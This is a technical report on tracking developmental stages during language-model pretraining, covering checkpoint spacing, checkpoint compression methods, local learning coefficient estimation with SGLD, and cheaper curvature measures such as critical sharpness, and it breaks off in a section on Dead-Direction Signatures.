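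The 267 checkpoints of Ai2's smallest OLMo-2 model described in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* average about 15 billion tokens apart. Ai2 has also released a separate, more closely spaced set of 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this set and some checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, and its experiments took only about six hours on the GPU of an Apple computer.

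Spacing checkpoints by steps can be misleading when comparing models, because batch sizes differ. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model used batches twice as large as the 7-billion-parameter model's. According to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the larger model had therefore seen about 8.4 billion tokens by step 1,000, while the smaller one reached that count at step 2,000. Neither model has a released checkpoint between initialization and step 1,000.

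Missing early checkpoints have limited what two studies could date. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia models begin to prefer correct word forms by about 100 million tokens and that this preference levels off between 1 and 10 billion. They could not date the start of this preference in Olmo 3 because there were no public checkpoints near it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. In Apertus, these directions were already present at the first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through training, so they could have formed at any time before that.

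The last column of the table assumes that a transition happens at the same token count in every model, which is doubtful. In the study by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues, Olmo 3 levelled off at 10 to 100 billion tokens, about ten times later than Pythia. A transition that late would span many of Olmo 3's checkpoints but could fall entirely between two of Apertus's.

### A rule for spacing checkpoints

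Models tend to change quickly early in training and more slowly later, which suggests spacing checkpoints in proportion to the amount of training so far. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) follows a simple version of this, with 28 checkpoints for each small model: one every million words up to 9 million, every 10 million up to 90 million, and every 100 million up to a billion.

For a more general rule, let the gap be at most a fraction c of the steps completed. The run saves at every step until step 1/c, and after that each checkpoint comes (1 + c) times as late as the one before. A change that begins at one point in training and ends at q times that point then has about this many checkpoints in it:

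log q / log(1 + c)

If each checkpoint is saved at a token count 10% higher than the last (c = 10%), any change that takes a doubling of training tokens will span about seven checkpoints, whether it starts at 100 million tokens or at 1 trillion.

This becomes too coarse late in a long run. In the example run, the last gap would be nearly 2 trillion tokens, and the whole midtraining phase could fit inside it. The gap therefore needs an upper limit of G steps. The run then saves 1/c checkpoints while it saves at every step, about (log G)/c while the gap grows, and S/G − 1/c at the constant gap that follows, where S is the total number of steps and log is the natural logarithm. Adding these up gives:

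number of checkpoints ≈ S/G + (log G)/c

Even spacing would also need S/G checkpoints, so the early detail adds only (log G)/c. In the example run of 270,000 steps, with G at 270 and c at 10%, that is 56 more checkpoints, or 112 terabytes. A team that must stay at 1,000 checkpoints can set G to 286, which widens the late gaps from 20 billion tokens to about 21 billion. The transition between 128 million and 4 billion tokens would then contain about 25 checkpoints, compared with none under even spacing.

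Pythia's schedule looks less efficient by this standard. Of its 154 checkpoints, 133 come after step 10,000, when the gap between checkpoints is less than 10% of the training so far. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the step number roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next. He et al. found that the final weight matrix reorganizes between steps 512 and 1,600, a range that includes only two checkpoints.

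The rule assumes that changes late in training are slow, but a new data mixture or learning-rate schedule can alter a model within a few hundred steps. Developers know in advance when they will make these switches, so they can restart the rule at each one, counting steps from that point. Each restart adds about 56 checkpoints.

Unplanned changes are harder to capture, and the best protection is probably to delay deletion. If the team in the example kept the weights from every recovery checkpoint for a week, at one every 38 minutes, it would need to store about 265 of them, or 530 terabytes. It could then keep a dense series of checkpoints around anything unusual it noticed within that week.

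### Compression that preserves the weights exactly

Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so a program can store one in full and record only the differences for the next. The BF16 format divides each weight's 16 bits into a sign, eight exponent bits that set the rough size, and seven mantissa bits that set the exact value within that range. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, compare the two versions of each weight with the XOR operation, which writes a 1 wherever two bits differ. For a weight that moves from 0.75 to the next larger BF16 value, the result is nearly all zeros:

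| | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint: 0.75 | 0 | 01111110 | 1000000 |
| Later checkpoint: 0.7539 | 0 | 01111110 | 1000001 |
| XOR | 0 | 00000000 | 0000001 |

The program next separates the exponent bits of all the weights from the mantissa bits. Most exponents don't change between checkpoints, so their stream is mostly zeros, while the mantissa stream looks much more random. Finally, the program compresses the exponents with Huffman coding, which gives the most common patterns the shortest codes. It does the same to the mantissas only where this saves enough space. To restore the later checkpoint, a program reverses the coding and applies XOR again with the earlier checkpoint.

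When the differences between successive Amber checkpoints were compressed, the exponent stream shrank to as little as 7% of its original size, but the mantissa stream shrank only to between 69% and 92%. Later in training, when the weights were changing less, the whole difference file was as small as 38% of the size of a checkpoint.

*Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2024) describes LMC, a compressor developed at IBM for speed. LMC splits each 16-bit result into two bytes and groups the more stable bytes together. If a block repeats a single value, LMC stores that value and a count. It builds a new Huffman code for each of the other blocks, which are at most 64 kilobytes. With 16 processor cores, it compressed 2.78 GiB per second to about 60% of the original size. A machine running at that speed would need about 11 minutes to compress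 the example run's 2-terabyte checkpoint, and 250 machines sharing the work would need a few seconds.

XOR handles small changes in a weight poorly when they alter its exponent. The BF16 values 0.9961 and 1 are neighbours, but eight of their 16 bits differ. Srinivasan Ashok's ULPack avoids this by numbering all possible values in order and storing how many places a weight has moved. It also uses the earlier weight's exponent to predict the size of the move. BF16 values are closer together near zero, so a change of 0.001 moves a weight of 0.01 about 16 places but may not move a weight of 1 at all.

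In tests on BLOOM, ULPack compressed checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart to 33% of their original size, compared with 45% for ZipNN, an earlier method. This result comes from one of the model's 72 files during the last 3% of training, when small updates make compression easiest. With checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, the compressed size fell from 67% early in training to 46% near the end. The early checkpoints that matter most for finding stages are therefore the hardest to compress, but there are few of them under the spacing rule above.

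Checkpoints saved closer together compress better, which partly offsets the space needed for the extra ones. When Srinivasan Ashok halved the gap from 10,000 steps to 5,000, the average compressed size fell from 57% to 53%, so twice as many checkpoints took up about 1.85 times the space.

The bitmask method in *BitSnap* is simpler. It stores one bit per weight to mark whether the weight changed, followed by the 2-byte entries for those that did. If n is the number of weights and k the number that changed, the size in bytes is:

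n/8 + 2k

Peng and colleagues found that only 15% of the weights in a small model, GPT-2 Medium, changed between steps 500 and 501. The formula then gives 0.425 bytes per weight instead of 2, which is nearly five times smaller. Their headline figure of 16 times smaller applies only if no weight changes. The method suits recovery checkpoints a few steps apart. Over the 270 steps between the example run's checkpoints, most weights could easily change, and the method saves nothing once 94% have changed.

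All these methods make checkpoints harder to analyze. If each checkpoint is stored as a difference from the one before, reading the 500th means restoring the previous 499, and one damaged file makes all the later checkpoints unreadable. Storing every 20th checkpoint in full would limit the chain to 19 differences. If each difference takes 40% of the space of a full checkpoint, this would raise the average only to 43%, and the example run would need about 0.86 petabytes instead of 2.

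### Lossy compression and what it might distort

Checkpoint files can be much smaller if the restored weights don't have to be exact. Kim and Belyaev (2025), in *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints*, start from ExCP, an earlier method that sets small weight changes to zero and rounds the rest to a few representative values. They then compress the rounded values without further loss, using a small neural network to predict each one from the values around the same position in the previous checkpoint. Values that the network predicts well need very few bits. On Pythia's 410-million-parameter model, the files were about 90 times smaller than the originals.

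*BitSnap* preserves the weights exactly but rounds the optimizer's stored values to 8 bits, which halves their size. The rounding does not affect statistics computed from the weights alone, but it could affect an experiment that restarts training.

| Method | What it compresses | Exact? | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR and Huffman coding (Heilper and Singer) | Weights | Yes | As little as 38% |
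| LMC | Weights | Yes | About 60% |
| ULPack | Weights | Yes | 33% late in training, 67% early |
| *BitSnap*, bitmask | Weights | Yes | About 21% if 15% of weights changed |
| *BitSnap*, rounding | Optimizer values | No | 50% |
| Kim and Belyaev | Weights and optimizer values | No | About 1% |

Lossless compression cannot affect any checkpoint statistic, because the restored weights are identical. Kim and Belyaev's evidence on lossy compression concerns the restored model's performance and its ability to continue training. A model can pass both tests even if the shape of the loss around its weights has changed. Peng and colleagues warn that aggressive pruning can make the loss jump when training resumes, and that the run may then need hundreds or thousands of steps to recover.

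The LLC formula gives a rough idea of how far compression could shift the estimate. If compression raises the checkpoint's loss by 0.01 and the average loss during sampling stays the same, the estimate falls by 0.01 × nβ, where nβ is the formula's scaling factor. At Hoogland and colleagues' setting of 21.7, the estimate would fall by about 0.2, compared with the fall of 1.57 that marked their third stage. At an nβ of 1,000, the fall would be 10, enough to hide such a stage or create a false one. The error also varies with how much the weights are changing, so it would not simply cancel between checkpoints.

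Hessian sharpness has no equally simple correction. Before relying on lossy files, a team should keep a few checkpoints from different parts of training in exact form, compute the statistics on both the exact and lossy versions, and check that the differences are smaller than those between repeated estimates.

Saving the weights in BF16 is mildly lossy compression if the optimizer works with 32-bit weights, since rounding can change each one by up to 0.4%. Large models usually run on copies with 16 bits or fewer, so the model's loss should barely change. But the sampler that estimates the LLC moves the weights in very small steps, and many of these would have no effect if it rounded the weights to BF16 each time. It should therefore convert the weights back to 32 bits before it starts.

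## Estimating loss-landscape degeneracy in billion-parameter models

Changes in the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) divided the training of a 3-million-parameter model into five stages, but the estimates took over 30 times as long as training. For models thousands of times larger, the main questions are how many sampling steps an estimate needs and whether the result still measures the LLC.

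### The definition and the estimator

Let L(w) be the average loss of the weights w over all the text that the data source could produce, and let w* be the checkpoint, which the definition assumes to be a local minimum of L. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near w* whose loss is within ε of L(w*). As ε shrinks toward zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, is 1 in simple cases such as the bowl and the valley, and the logarithmic factor then disappears.

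To estimate λ, the sampler aims to visit weights near the checkpoint with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

where Lₙ is the loss on a sample of n examples. As in the small-model experiments, the estimate is nβ times the rise in average loss during sampling. Each step of the sampler (SGLD) changes the weights as follows:

w ← w − (η/2) · [nβ · g + γ(w − w*)] + √η · ξ

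The last column of the table gives the settings that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Symbol or term | Meaning | Setting for Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| β | Inverse temperature: with n, sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss | nβ = 30 |
| γ | Localization strength: the pull back toward the checkpoint | 300 |
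| g | Gradient of the loss on one batch | 32 passages of 2,048 tokens |
| η | Step size | 10⁻³ for the smallest model, 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest |
| ξ | Fresh random noise for each weight, from a standard normal distribution | |
| Chain | One run of the sampler from the checkpoint | 4 chains |
| Draw | The weights after one step, and their loss | 200 per chain below 1 billion parameters, 100 above |

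Watanabe proved that the estimate is correct on average for large n if β = 1/log n and the sampler follows the stated probabilities exactly. SGLD computes gradients on small batches, which makes it fast enough for large datasets, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Urdshals and colleagues used a variant with RMSProp preconditioning. Like the RMSProp optimizer, it gives each weight its own step size based on how large its recent gradients have been.

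### One estimate, step by step

With invented losses and the Pythia settings, an estimate goes like this:

1. Load the checkpoint and compute its loss on a few batches of probe data. Suppose the loss is 2.5.
2. Start a chain at the checkpoint. Compute the loss and gradient on one batch, record the loss, and update the weights with the formula above.
3. Repeat until the chain has taken all its steps. Discard the burn-in, the early draws during which the loss is still climbing.
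4. Run the other chains from the same checkpoint with different noise. Suppose the average losses of the four chains are 5.7, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.0, or 5.85 overall.
5. Subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ. The estimate is 30 × (5.85 − 2.5) = 100.5.

The four chains individually give estimates from 96 to 105. This spread indicates how noisy the sampling is, but it would not reveal an error that all four share. For example, if every chain stopped before its loss levelled off, all four estimates would be too low.

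Furman and Lau consider the step size the most important setting. To choose it, they recommend a check from an exact sampling method that accepts or rejects each step with a probability that depends on the numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but researchers can still compute this probability and choose a step size at which it averages 0.90 to 0.95.

### Tests where the true value is known

Researchers can calculate the true learning coefficient of a deep linear network with a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the loss landscape is highly degenerate.

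Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely matched the formula across the whole range. In the largest class, each chain took 50,000 steps, and only the last 10% counted toward the estimate. A few chains in the study diverged and gave no result.

Furman and Lau also tracked small deep linear networks during training. These networks learn the directions of the target matrix one at a time, and the estimated LLC rose with each new direction. To handle checkpoints that were not at a minimum, they replaced the correct outputs with the network's current outputs, which gave the checkpoint the lowest possible loss. For a language model, the equivalent would be to use the checkpoint's predicted probabilities as the target instead of the actual next token. The experiment tested the estimator, but the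 LLC was not needed to detect the stages because they were also visible in the ordinary loss.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, noted that the main comparison has a weakness, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all weight settings that solve the task perfectly, and a randomly chosen solution can have a higher one. They therefore constructed solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. This was practical in networks of up to 100 million weights for the most degenerate solutions, but only up to about 10,000 weights for ordinary ones.

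They used these networks to compare five samplers. All five got the right average at some step size, but for plain SGLD, many chains diverged at those step sizes. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning and a similar Adam-based version were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. These two samplers also ranked networks by true LLC more accurately, which matters more than the exact values when researchers compare checkpoints.

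Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because it fails more visibly. When its step size is too large, the loss spikes and the estimates become impossibly high, while the Adam version gets worse gradually. RMSProp also failed more visibly than plain SGLD when they estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in a four-layer language model without feed-forward blocks. It returned no number when the step size was too large, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. RMSProp's curves over training were also consistent, unlike SGLD's.

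No theory yet explains why any of these samplers work. The known guarantees for SGLD require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient has degree 2N − 1, and the condition fails for any such network with two or more layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining the samplers' success near a checkpoint as an open problem.

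Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. In these networks, each direction that leaves the set of perfect solutions adds exactly ½ to the LLC. In other models, the loss along such a direction can be flatter than a parabola, as w⁴ is near zero, and the direction then adds less than ½. Success on deep linear networks therefore doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate for language models, and Furman and Lau don't claim that it does.

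### Compute and memory for the example run

Sampling budgets differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) used 4,400 forward-backward passes per checkpoint and reports that the literature recommends 10,000 to 1,000,000. Timaeus, a research organization where several of the LLC's developers have worked, reports that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often give consistent measurements even for large models. It also found that the number of draws needed grows much more slowly than the number of weights.

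The table applies these budgets to all 1,000 checkpoints of the example run, assuming that each pass processes 32,768 tokens (16 passages of 2,048) and that each token takes as much computation as in training. The last column uses the earlier estimate of $17 million for the training computation.

| Budget for each checkpoint | Passes | Share of the 20 trillion training tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
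| Timaeus, taken as 4 chains of 200 draws | 800 | 0.13% | $22,000 |
| Shirodkar and Narayanan | 4,400 | 0.72% | $120,000 |
| Low end of the literature | 10,000 | 1.6% | $280,000 |
| One chain as long as Furman and Lau's longest | 50,000 | 8.2% | $1.4 million |
| High end of the literature | 1,000,000 | 164% | $28 million |

At the low budgets, tracking the LLC through a frontier run would cost less than storing the weights for a year, but at the highest it would cost more than training the model.

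The estimates for Pythia are close to the table's least compute-intensive row. Four chains of 100 steps, with 65,536 tokens per batch, process about 26 million tokens, the same as 800 passes of 32,768 tokens. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this took about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU, or 86 trillion operations per second. The training estimate assumed 400 trillion, so sampling could take nearly five times as much GPU time as the table shows.

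Part of the reason is probably that the sampler updates every weight after each small batch. Training in the example run makes one update per 74 million tokens, while the sampler would make about 2,300 updates over the same number of tokens. The table also leaves out the trial runs needed to choose the settings.

Timaeus reports that sampling takes more memory than training, but that the usual methods of splitting a model across machines keep this manageable. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also run the sampler on it. The sampler has to hold the weights it is updating, the fixed checkpoint, the gradient and, with RMSProp, a running average for each weight. If the checkpoint takes 2 bytes per weight and the others take 4 each, the example run needs 14 terabytes, plus memory for the activations. The 14 terabytes would fill 175 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each,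 seven times as many as the checkpoint alone would.

With 4,400 passes per checkpoint, those 175 GPUs could process all 1,000 checkpoints in about a week if they ran as efficiently as in training, or in about a month if they ran as efficiently as in the Pythia estimates. Training on 2,000 GPUs would take 87 days, so far fewer GPUs could keep up with the run. If a few thousand passes are enough, computing power is therefore not the main obstacle.

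### Compressibility and the LLC in Pythia

In early 2025, Timaeus planned to apply its methods that year to models with tens of billions of parameters, and possibly hundreds of billions. The Pythia study, co-written by several Timaeus researchers and released that October, went up to 6.9 billion. It used compressibility as an independent check on its LLC estimates, because nobody can calculate the true LLC of such models.

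Theory links the LLC to message length. Suppose a sender transmits n passages of text to someone who knows the model's architecture but not its weights. The sender first transmits the weights to limited precision, then encodes the text using the model's predictions. Sending the weights more precisely takes more bits but shortens the encoded text. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, some code of this kind exceeds the ideal message length by about λ log n, where λ is the LLC, so a lower LLC means a shorter message. For a model with d weights and no degeneracy, the excess is (d/2) log n.

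They then give a less formal argument about quantization, which rounds every weight to a point on a grid. If the grid has spacing h, each cell has a volume of about h^d. Requiring this volume to be no larger than the volume of weights within the loss tolerance, roughly ε^λ, gives:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

This is only a rough guide, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. In the valley w₁², for example, w₁ must stay within √ε of zero, just as in the bowl. An evenly spaced grid therefore has to be equally fine in both, although the formula predicts that the valley needs half as many bits.

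The experiment used Pythia checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, leaving out later ones because the original training seemed unstable there. At each checkpoint, the weights were limited to a range, which was divided into equal intervals, and every weight was rounded to the nearest grid point. The range was chosen to keep the loss as low as possible. The measure of compressibility was the smallest number of intervals that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

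They also tried factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Keeping only the 1,024 largest singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix halves the number of stored entries, from 16.8 million to 8.4 million. They factorized selected layers, avoiding the first, the last and any two in a row, and again looked for the amount of compression that raised the loss by 0.5.

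| Change to the model | Relation to the estimated LLC | Where the relation is weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization with the best range | Linear over much of training (R² of at least 0.98) | Some checkpoints lie off the line, and the fits exclude them |
| Quantization with the range set by the largest weight | Models with a higher LLC need more intervals | The linear fits are worse |
| Factorization | Models with a higher LLC mostly compress less | The curve levels off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
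| Noise in proportion to each weight | Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerate less noise | No straight line |
| Noise of the same size for all weights | No simple relation | The changing size of the weights probably interferes |
| Removing random attention heads and retraining | No comparison | The loss curves were too irregular |

The linear fit for quantization is the main result, but it is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. The LLC and the number of intervals needed both rise throughout training in most of these models. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same checkpoints will be strongly correlated, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the intervals against the training step gives similar curves. They also chose which checkpoints to include in each fit. By their argument, the LLC should be linear in the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of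 intervals. The paper describes the relationship as linear both in bits and in intervals, and over a narrow range the two would look much the same.

A more convincing test would compare checkpoints at which the LLC falls or levels off, since a measure that only tracks training time would keep rising. There were few such checkpoints, because the LLC rose smoothly in all but the smallest models (14 to 70 million parameters). The study's measurements also began too late to capture the early reorganization of Pythia's final weight matrix, which He and colleagues placed between steps 512 and 1,600. The results therefore support the estimator to some extent but provide little evidence on whether the LLC can locate stages in large models.

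### What the estimates for large models measure

Urdshals and colleagues report LLC estimates in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights, and call these values unrealistic. Low values are possible, since the LLC can be anything up to half the number of weights, or about 3.5 billion for the largest model. But with a λ of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the quantization formula predicts less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The study can therefore test whether the relation is linear, but the theory cannot account for its slope.

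In practice, the estimates also change with the inverse temperature β, although in theory any β should give the same answer because multiplying the rise in loss by nβ cancels its effect. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates with Watanabe's β = 1/log n. If n counts the 146 million passages that Pythia trained on, that setting would make nβ nearly 8 million, compared with the 30 they used.

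At such a low nβ, the sampler moves far from the checkpoint. An estimate of 100 means that the average loss during sampling was 3.3 higher than at the checkpoint, so the correct token typically received about 1/28 of the probability it was given at the checkpoint. Such a model has lost much of what it learned, whereas the LLC describes the landscape as the allowed increase in loss shrinks to zero. Quantization up to a loss increase of 0.5 also changes the model substantially. The two measures may agree because both reflect how well a model withstands large changes to its weights, which is not necessarily the same as the LLC.

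The pull toward the checkpoint has an effect too. Along a direction where the loss is ½hx², with x the distance from the checkpoint, an exact sampler would give a contribution of

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

The true contribution of a direction is ½ for any positive curvature h. With nβ at 30 and γ at 300, a direction contributes ¼ if its curvature is 10 and less than 0.05 if its curvature is 1. The estimator therefore barely counts directions with low curvature, which may partly explain the low values. Raising nβ lets it detect more of them. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature similarly acts like a control on how finely the sampler resolves the landscape.

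The chains are also much shorter than those in the validation tests. Furman and Lau advise that larger models need smaller steps and therefore more of them, and they used 50,000 steps per chain for networks of 100 million weights. The chains for Pythia models with a billion or more parameters had only 100 steps. Timaeus found that short chains give consistent results, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the results are accurate.

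Most of this evidence comes from the method's developers. Shirodkar and Narayanan, who are outside that group and propose an alternative that needs less compute, also tested the method. On small regression models with a known learning coefficient, their LLC estimates averaged 99% of the true value, though they had used the true values to tune the sampler. On transformers of four widths that learned modular addition, the estimates did not consistently rise or fall with width, even with nine times as much sampling. The estimator may have failed, or the estimates may be correct, since wider models that learn the same algorithm may have similar LLCs.

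### Comparing checkpoints from one run

Estimates with the wrong absolute values can still be useful for finding stages. Suppose the estimate is some function f of the true LLC, and that f is smooth, always increasing and the same at every checkpoint. Then the slope of the estimated curve at time t is:

f′(λ) · dλ/dt

Since f′ is positive, this slope is zero exactly where the true LLC is flat. Hoogland and colleagues place their stage boundaries at those points, so the boundaries would be in the right places even if every value were wrong by a large factor. Comparing different models is much less reliable, because changing the architecture or sampler settings changes f, so Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings.

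The benchmark gives some support for this approach. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD underestimated the LLC of the most degenerate solutions but was accurate for ordinary ones, while the RMSProp version overestimated the LLC of ordinary ones. Both errors exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of solution but preserve their order.

The weak point is the assumption that f stays the same throughout training. If the curvature along a direction doubles from 5 to 10, the formula above raises that direction's contribution from about 0.17 to 0.25, although the true contribution is still ½. A period when the landscape steepens could therefore look like a rise in complexity, and the end of that period could look like a stage boundary. Growing weights could have a similar effect, because the pull toward the checkpoint depends on absolute distance.

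Researchers can test for this by repeating the estimates with different values of nβ and γ. If a boundary moves when the settings change, it probably reflects the sampler's resolution rather than the model. In the example run, three sets of estimates at 4,400 passes per checkpoint would use about 2% of the training tokens, a reasonable amount of compute for checking whether a boundary is real.

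## Cheaper measures of curvature and degeneracy

In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed statistics that take much less computation than the local learning coefficient (LLC). One proposed critical sharpness, which measures curvature, and the other proposed Dead-Direction Signatures, which measure degeneracy. Of the two, researchers have tracked only critical sharpness through a large language model's training, and they have not yet located a developmental stage in such a model with either.

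### Why Hessian sharpness is impractical in large runs

Hessian sharpness matters to developers because it limits the learning rate. If the loss along some direction is ½hx², a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. The loss falls if η is below 2/h and rises if η is above it. Hessian sharpness is the largest h in any direction, so it sets the largest stable learning rate.

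In small networks trained at a constant learning rate η, sharpness usually falls at first, then rises to about 2/η and oscillates around that value. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the oscillation the edge of stability.

A solver finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, explain why this rarely works in large runs. The solver can need hundreds of multiplications and may still fail to converge. Each multiplication also requires differentiating the gradient computation, and fast attention code such as FlashAttention usually doesn't support second derivatives. Most studies of sharpness have therefore used models of about 10 million parameters.

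The amount of computation depends on the batch size. If the solver needs 200 multiplications, each equivalent to two forward-backward passes, one reading would take the equivalent of 400 passes over the batch. With the example run's training batches of 74 million tokens, that is as much computation as 400 training steps, more than the 270 steps between saved checkpoints. A batch of 32,768 tokens would reduce it to the equivalent of training on only 13 million tokens, and the main obstacles would then be the software and the solver's convergence.

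Researchers can overcome both problems at moderate model sizes. Billa computed the largest Hessian eigenvalues for all 154 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, in about 30 seconds per checkpoint. The eigenvalues gave no signal before the models acquired new abilities.

### Critical sharpness

Critical sharpness avoids the Hessian by testing how far the next training step could go. Let w be the current weights and Δ the optimizer's update direction, so that a step with learning rate η moves the weights to w − ηΔ. The critical learning rate is the smallest η for which this step raises the loss, and:

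critical sharpness = 2 / critical learning rate

For the loss ½hx², this gives exactly h. Computing it requires only the loss at a few points along Δ, which a program can find with forward passes alone. Suppose the true critical learning rate is 0.00113 and the search starts from a guess of 0.0008:

1. The loss at 0.0008 is lower than at the current weights, so the program doubles the learning rate.
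2. The loss at 0.0016 is higher, so the critical value lies between 0.0008 and 0.0016.
3. The program tests the midpoint, 0.0012, where the loss is higher, and keeps the lower half of the interval.
4. It repeats this at 0.0010, 0.0011 and 0.00115, which narrows the interval to between 0.0011 and 0.00115.
5. The ends now differ by less than one part in 16, so the program stops and takes the middle, 0.001125. The critical sharpness is 2/0.001125, or about 1,780.

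This search took six forward passes. Kalra and colleagues usually needed five or six, because each search starts from the previous result. The first search, or one after a sudden instability, can take longer.

If the loss is close to quadratic along the update, critical sharpness is approximately ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg, where H is the Hessian and g the gradient. In plain gradient descent, Δ equals g, and the expression becomes a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues hᵢ:

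critical sharpness ≈ Σ cᵢ²hᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

Here cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. The average can't exceed the Hessian sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, and it equals the sharpness when the gradient lies entirely along the direction of highest curvature. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1 and gradient components of 1 and 3, the average is (100 + 9)/10 = 10.9, although the Hessian sharpness is 100. For Adam, a similar formula holds approximately, with the Hessian rescaled by Adam's step size for each weight.

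Because of the weights cᵢ², critical sharpness can change when the gradient changes direction, even if the curvature stays the same, which makes it harder to interpret. Kalra and colleagues, for example, trained a small image classifier on the whole dataset at every step and found that Hessian sharpness rose progressively while critical sharpness stayed nearly flat and then jumped. Someone who saw only the critical sharpness could have mistaken the jump for a sudden change in the landscape. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually.

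The two measures agreed better in a language model of about 100 million parameters. Both fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed roughly level while it was constant, and rose when it decayed. This is the largest model in which Kalra and colleagues compared critical sharpness directly with the rescaled Hessian.

A forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a forward-backward pass, so six forward passes take about as much as two training steps on the same batch. One measurement every 1,000 steps therefore adds about 0.2% to the training computation, or roughly $34,000 in the example run. Measuring at all 1,000 checkpoints would add about 0.7%.

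### OLMo-2 7B over 4 trillion tokens

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which cover 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. Critical sharpness fell rapidly at the start, then rose throughout the rest of pretraining and all of midtraining. They describe this as the first evidence of progressive sharpening in practical training at this scale.

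The public checkpoints lack the optimizer's stored values, so the researchers had to reconstruct the update direction. They kept the weights frozen throughout and first computed gradients on 100 batches to let Adam's running averages settle. They then measured the critical learning rate on each of the next 100 batches and averaged the results. Their batches held about 65,000 tokens, 60 times fewer than in the original training. They acknowledge that the smaller batches change the stability threshold but argue that the upward trend would still be visible.

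This reconstruction takes much more computation than six forward passes. The 200 gradients and roughly 600 forward passes amount to about 400 forward-backward passes, or 26 million tokens' worth of computation, the same as Timaeus's low budget for the LLC. Critical sharpness therefore requires little computation mainly when developers compute it during the run or save the full training state.

The learning-rate schedule alone could explain most of the curve. Sharpness tends to follow the stability threshold, which is inversely proportional to the learning rate. OLMo-2 7B's learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, then followed a cosine decay that would have reached a tenth of the peak rate at 5 trillion tokens. When pretraining stopped at 4 trillion tokens, the learning rate was about 19% of its peak, so the threshold had risen more than fivefold since that peak. In midtraining, the learning rate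 fell to zero, which raised the threshold without limit.

A smooth rise in sharpness therefore doesn't mark a stage boundary by itself. Even a bend may reflect only the end of warmup or the start of a new schedule, whose timing the developers already know. They could partly remove this effect by tracking the ratio of the actual learning rate to the critical one. A sudden change in that ratio during a smooth part of the schedule would be worth investigating, though it could still come from a change in the gradient's direction.

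Among the same checkpoints, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, jumped from 25% to 58% at a single checkpoint, 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Kalra and colleagues report no corresponding jump in curvature, only a continuing rise in critical sharpness over midtraining. They also measured sharpness on different text in the two phases, so a difference in its level between pretraining and midtraining could come from the text.

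Critical sharpness may be more useful for planning a change of data than for detecting a stage. Kalra and colleagues define a relative version, which measures how large an update computed on one kind of text can be before it raises the loss on another. Starting from the pretrained OLMo-2 7B, they computed updates on mixtures of mathematics and the original web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness for the web text was about ten times higher than for the other tasks, so even a small step would have raised the loss on text the model had already learned. The limits on step size for the different tasks were equal at about 70% web text.

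They then trained the model for a billion tokens on various data mixtures. The best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge was at about 60% web text, close to the prediction. Developers could use this method before midtraining to estimate which abilities a new mixture might weaken.

### Dead-Direction Signatures

In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan measure degeneracy with the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability. A direction is dead if the Fisher information along it falls to zero as the weights move along it toward the minimum.

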